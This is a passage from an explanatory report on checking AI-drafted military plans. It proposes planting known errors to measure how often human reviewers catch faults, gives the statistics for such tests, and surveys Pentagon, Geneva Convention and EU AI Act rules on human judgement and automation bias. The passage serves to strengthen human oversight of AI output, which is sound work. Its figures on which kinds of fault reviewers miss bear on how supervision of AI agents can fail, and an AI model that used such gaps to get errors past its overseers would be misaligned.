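If a staff reviews only three of ten options, nobody looks at the other seven, which may include the best one. Some battle managers in the Air Force's trials valued the tools because they suggested things nobody had thought of. A staff could skim the titles of all ten, choose three that take clearly different approaches, and check only those closely. The Air Force has published no comparison of long and short lists, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain.

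### Planted errors

A staff that adopts any of these methods can plant errors in drafts to test whether its reviewers have become better at finding them. Someone outside the review team changes a distance in one draft, deletes a branch from another, logs the changes and counts how many the reviewers report. Airport security does this routinely with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then notifies the screener that the image was a test.

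The staff needs to plant a fair number of errors to get a useful estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find 18 out of 30, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42 to 75%. If they find 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50 and 69%. The staff should also count each kind of fault separately. Reviewers who find 18 of 20 wrong driving times but only two of 20 missing branches average 50%, although they catch 90% of one kind and 10% of the other.

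Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors the drafts contain. If reviewers find 60% of the planted errors and 12 real ones in the same drafts, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which eight remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so the best ones to plant are copies of errors the staff have missed before.

A detection rate would also help a body such as Army Cyber Command's board. If an agent completes 300 supervised tasks and its supervisors notice no errors, the board can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the agent's tasks contain an error the supervisors would notice. But if the supervisors notice only 30% of errors, up to about 3.3% of the tasks could contain an error.

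Planting errors makes them more common, which may itself keep reviewers alert. A staff that stops planting them after one good result could therefore start missing more again. Because a planted error could reach a unit in the field, a headquarters should use copies or exercise orders where it can, and otherwise have someone remove every logged change before the commander signs.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose a different kind of audit, in which officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions and colleagues challenge it. They want military academies to teach both habits, along with ways to work when the AI is unavailable. Written reasons would help an investigator understand why a commander accepted a plan, but they would not reveal an error that both the commander and the auditor had missed. An audit using plans whose errors are known in advance could reveal it.

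### What official rules require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" by any fixed measure. Because the directive covers weapons, software that only drafts plans falls outside it unless Congress adopts the House committee's proposal. Under the department's 2020 AI principles, which also cover other software, personnel are expected to use appropriate judgement and care and to remain responsible for the AI they use. An officer who signs a draft after reading it for one minute is responsible for the result, even if that was too little time to check it.

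The law of war sets a stricter standard for attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. This is a duty of effort, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. The duty doesn't cover evacuation or supply plans.

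The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias and to override the system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. But the act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

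None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate or requires an organisation to measure its own. A commander could set a local standard, for example that a logistics section may approve AI-drafted fuel annexes only after finding at least 45 of 50 planted faults. A section that passed would very probably catch more than three-quarters of such faults, but the test would not measure how well it notices other kinds of problem, such as a missing bridge.
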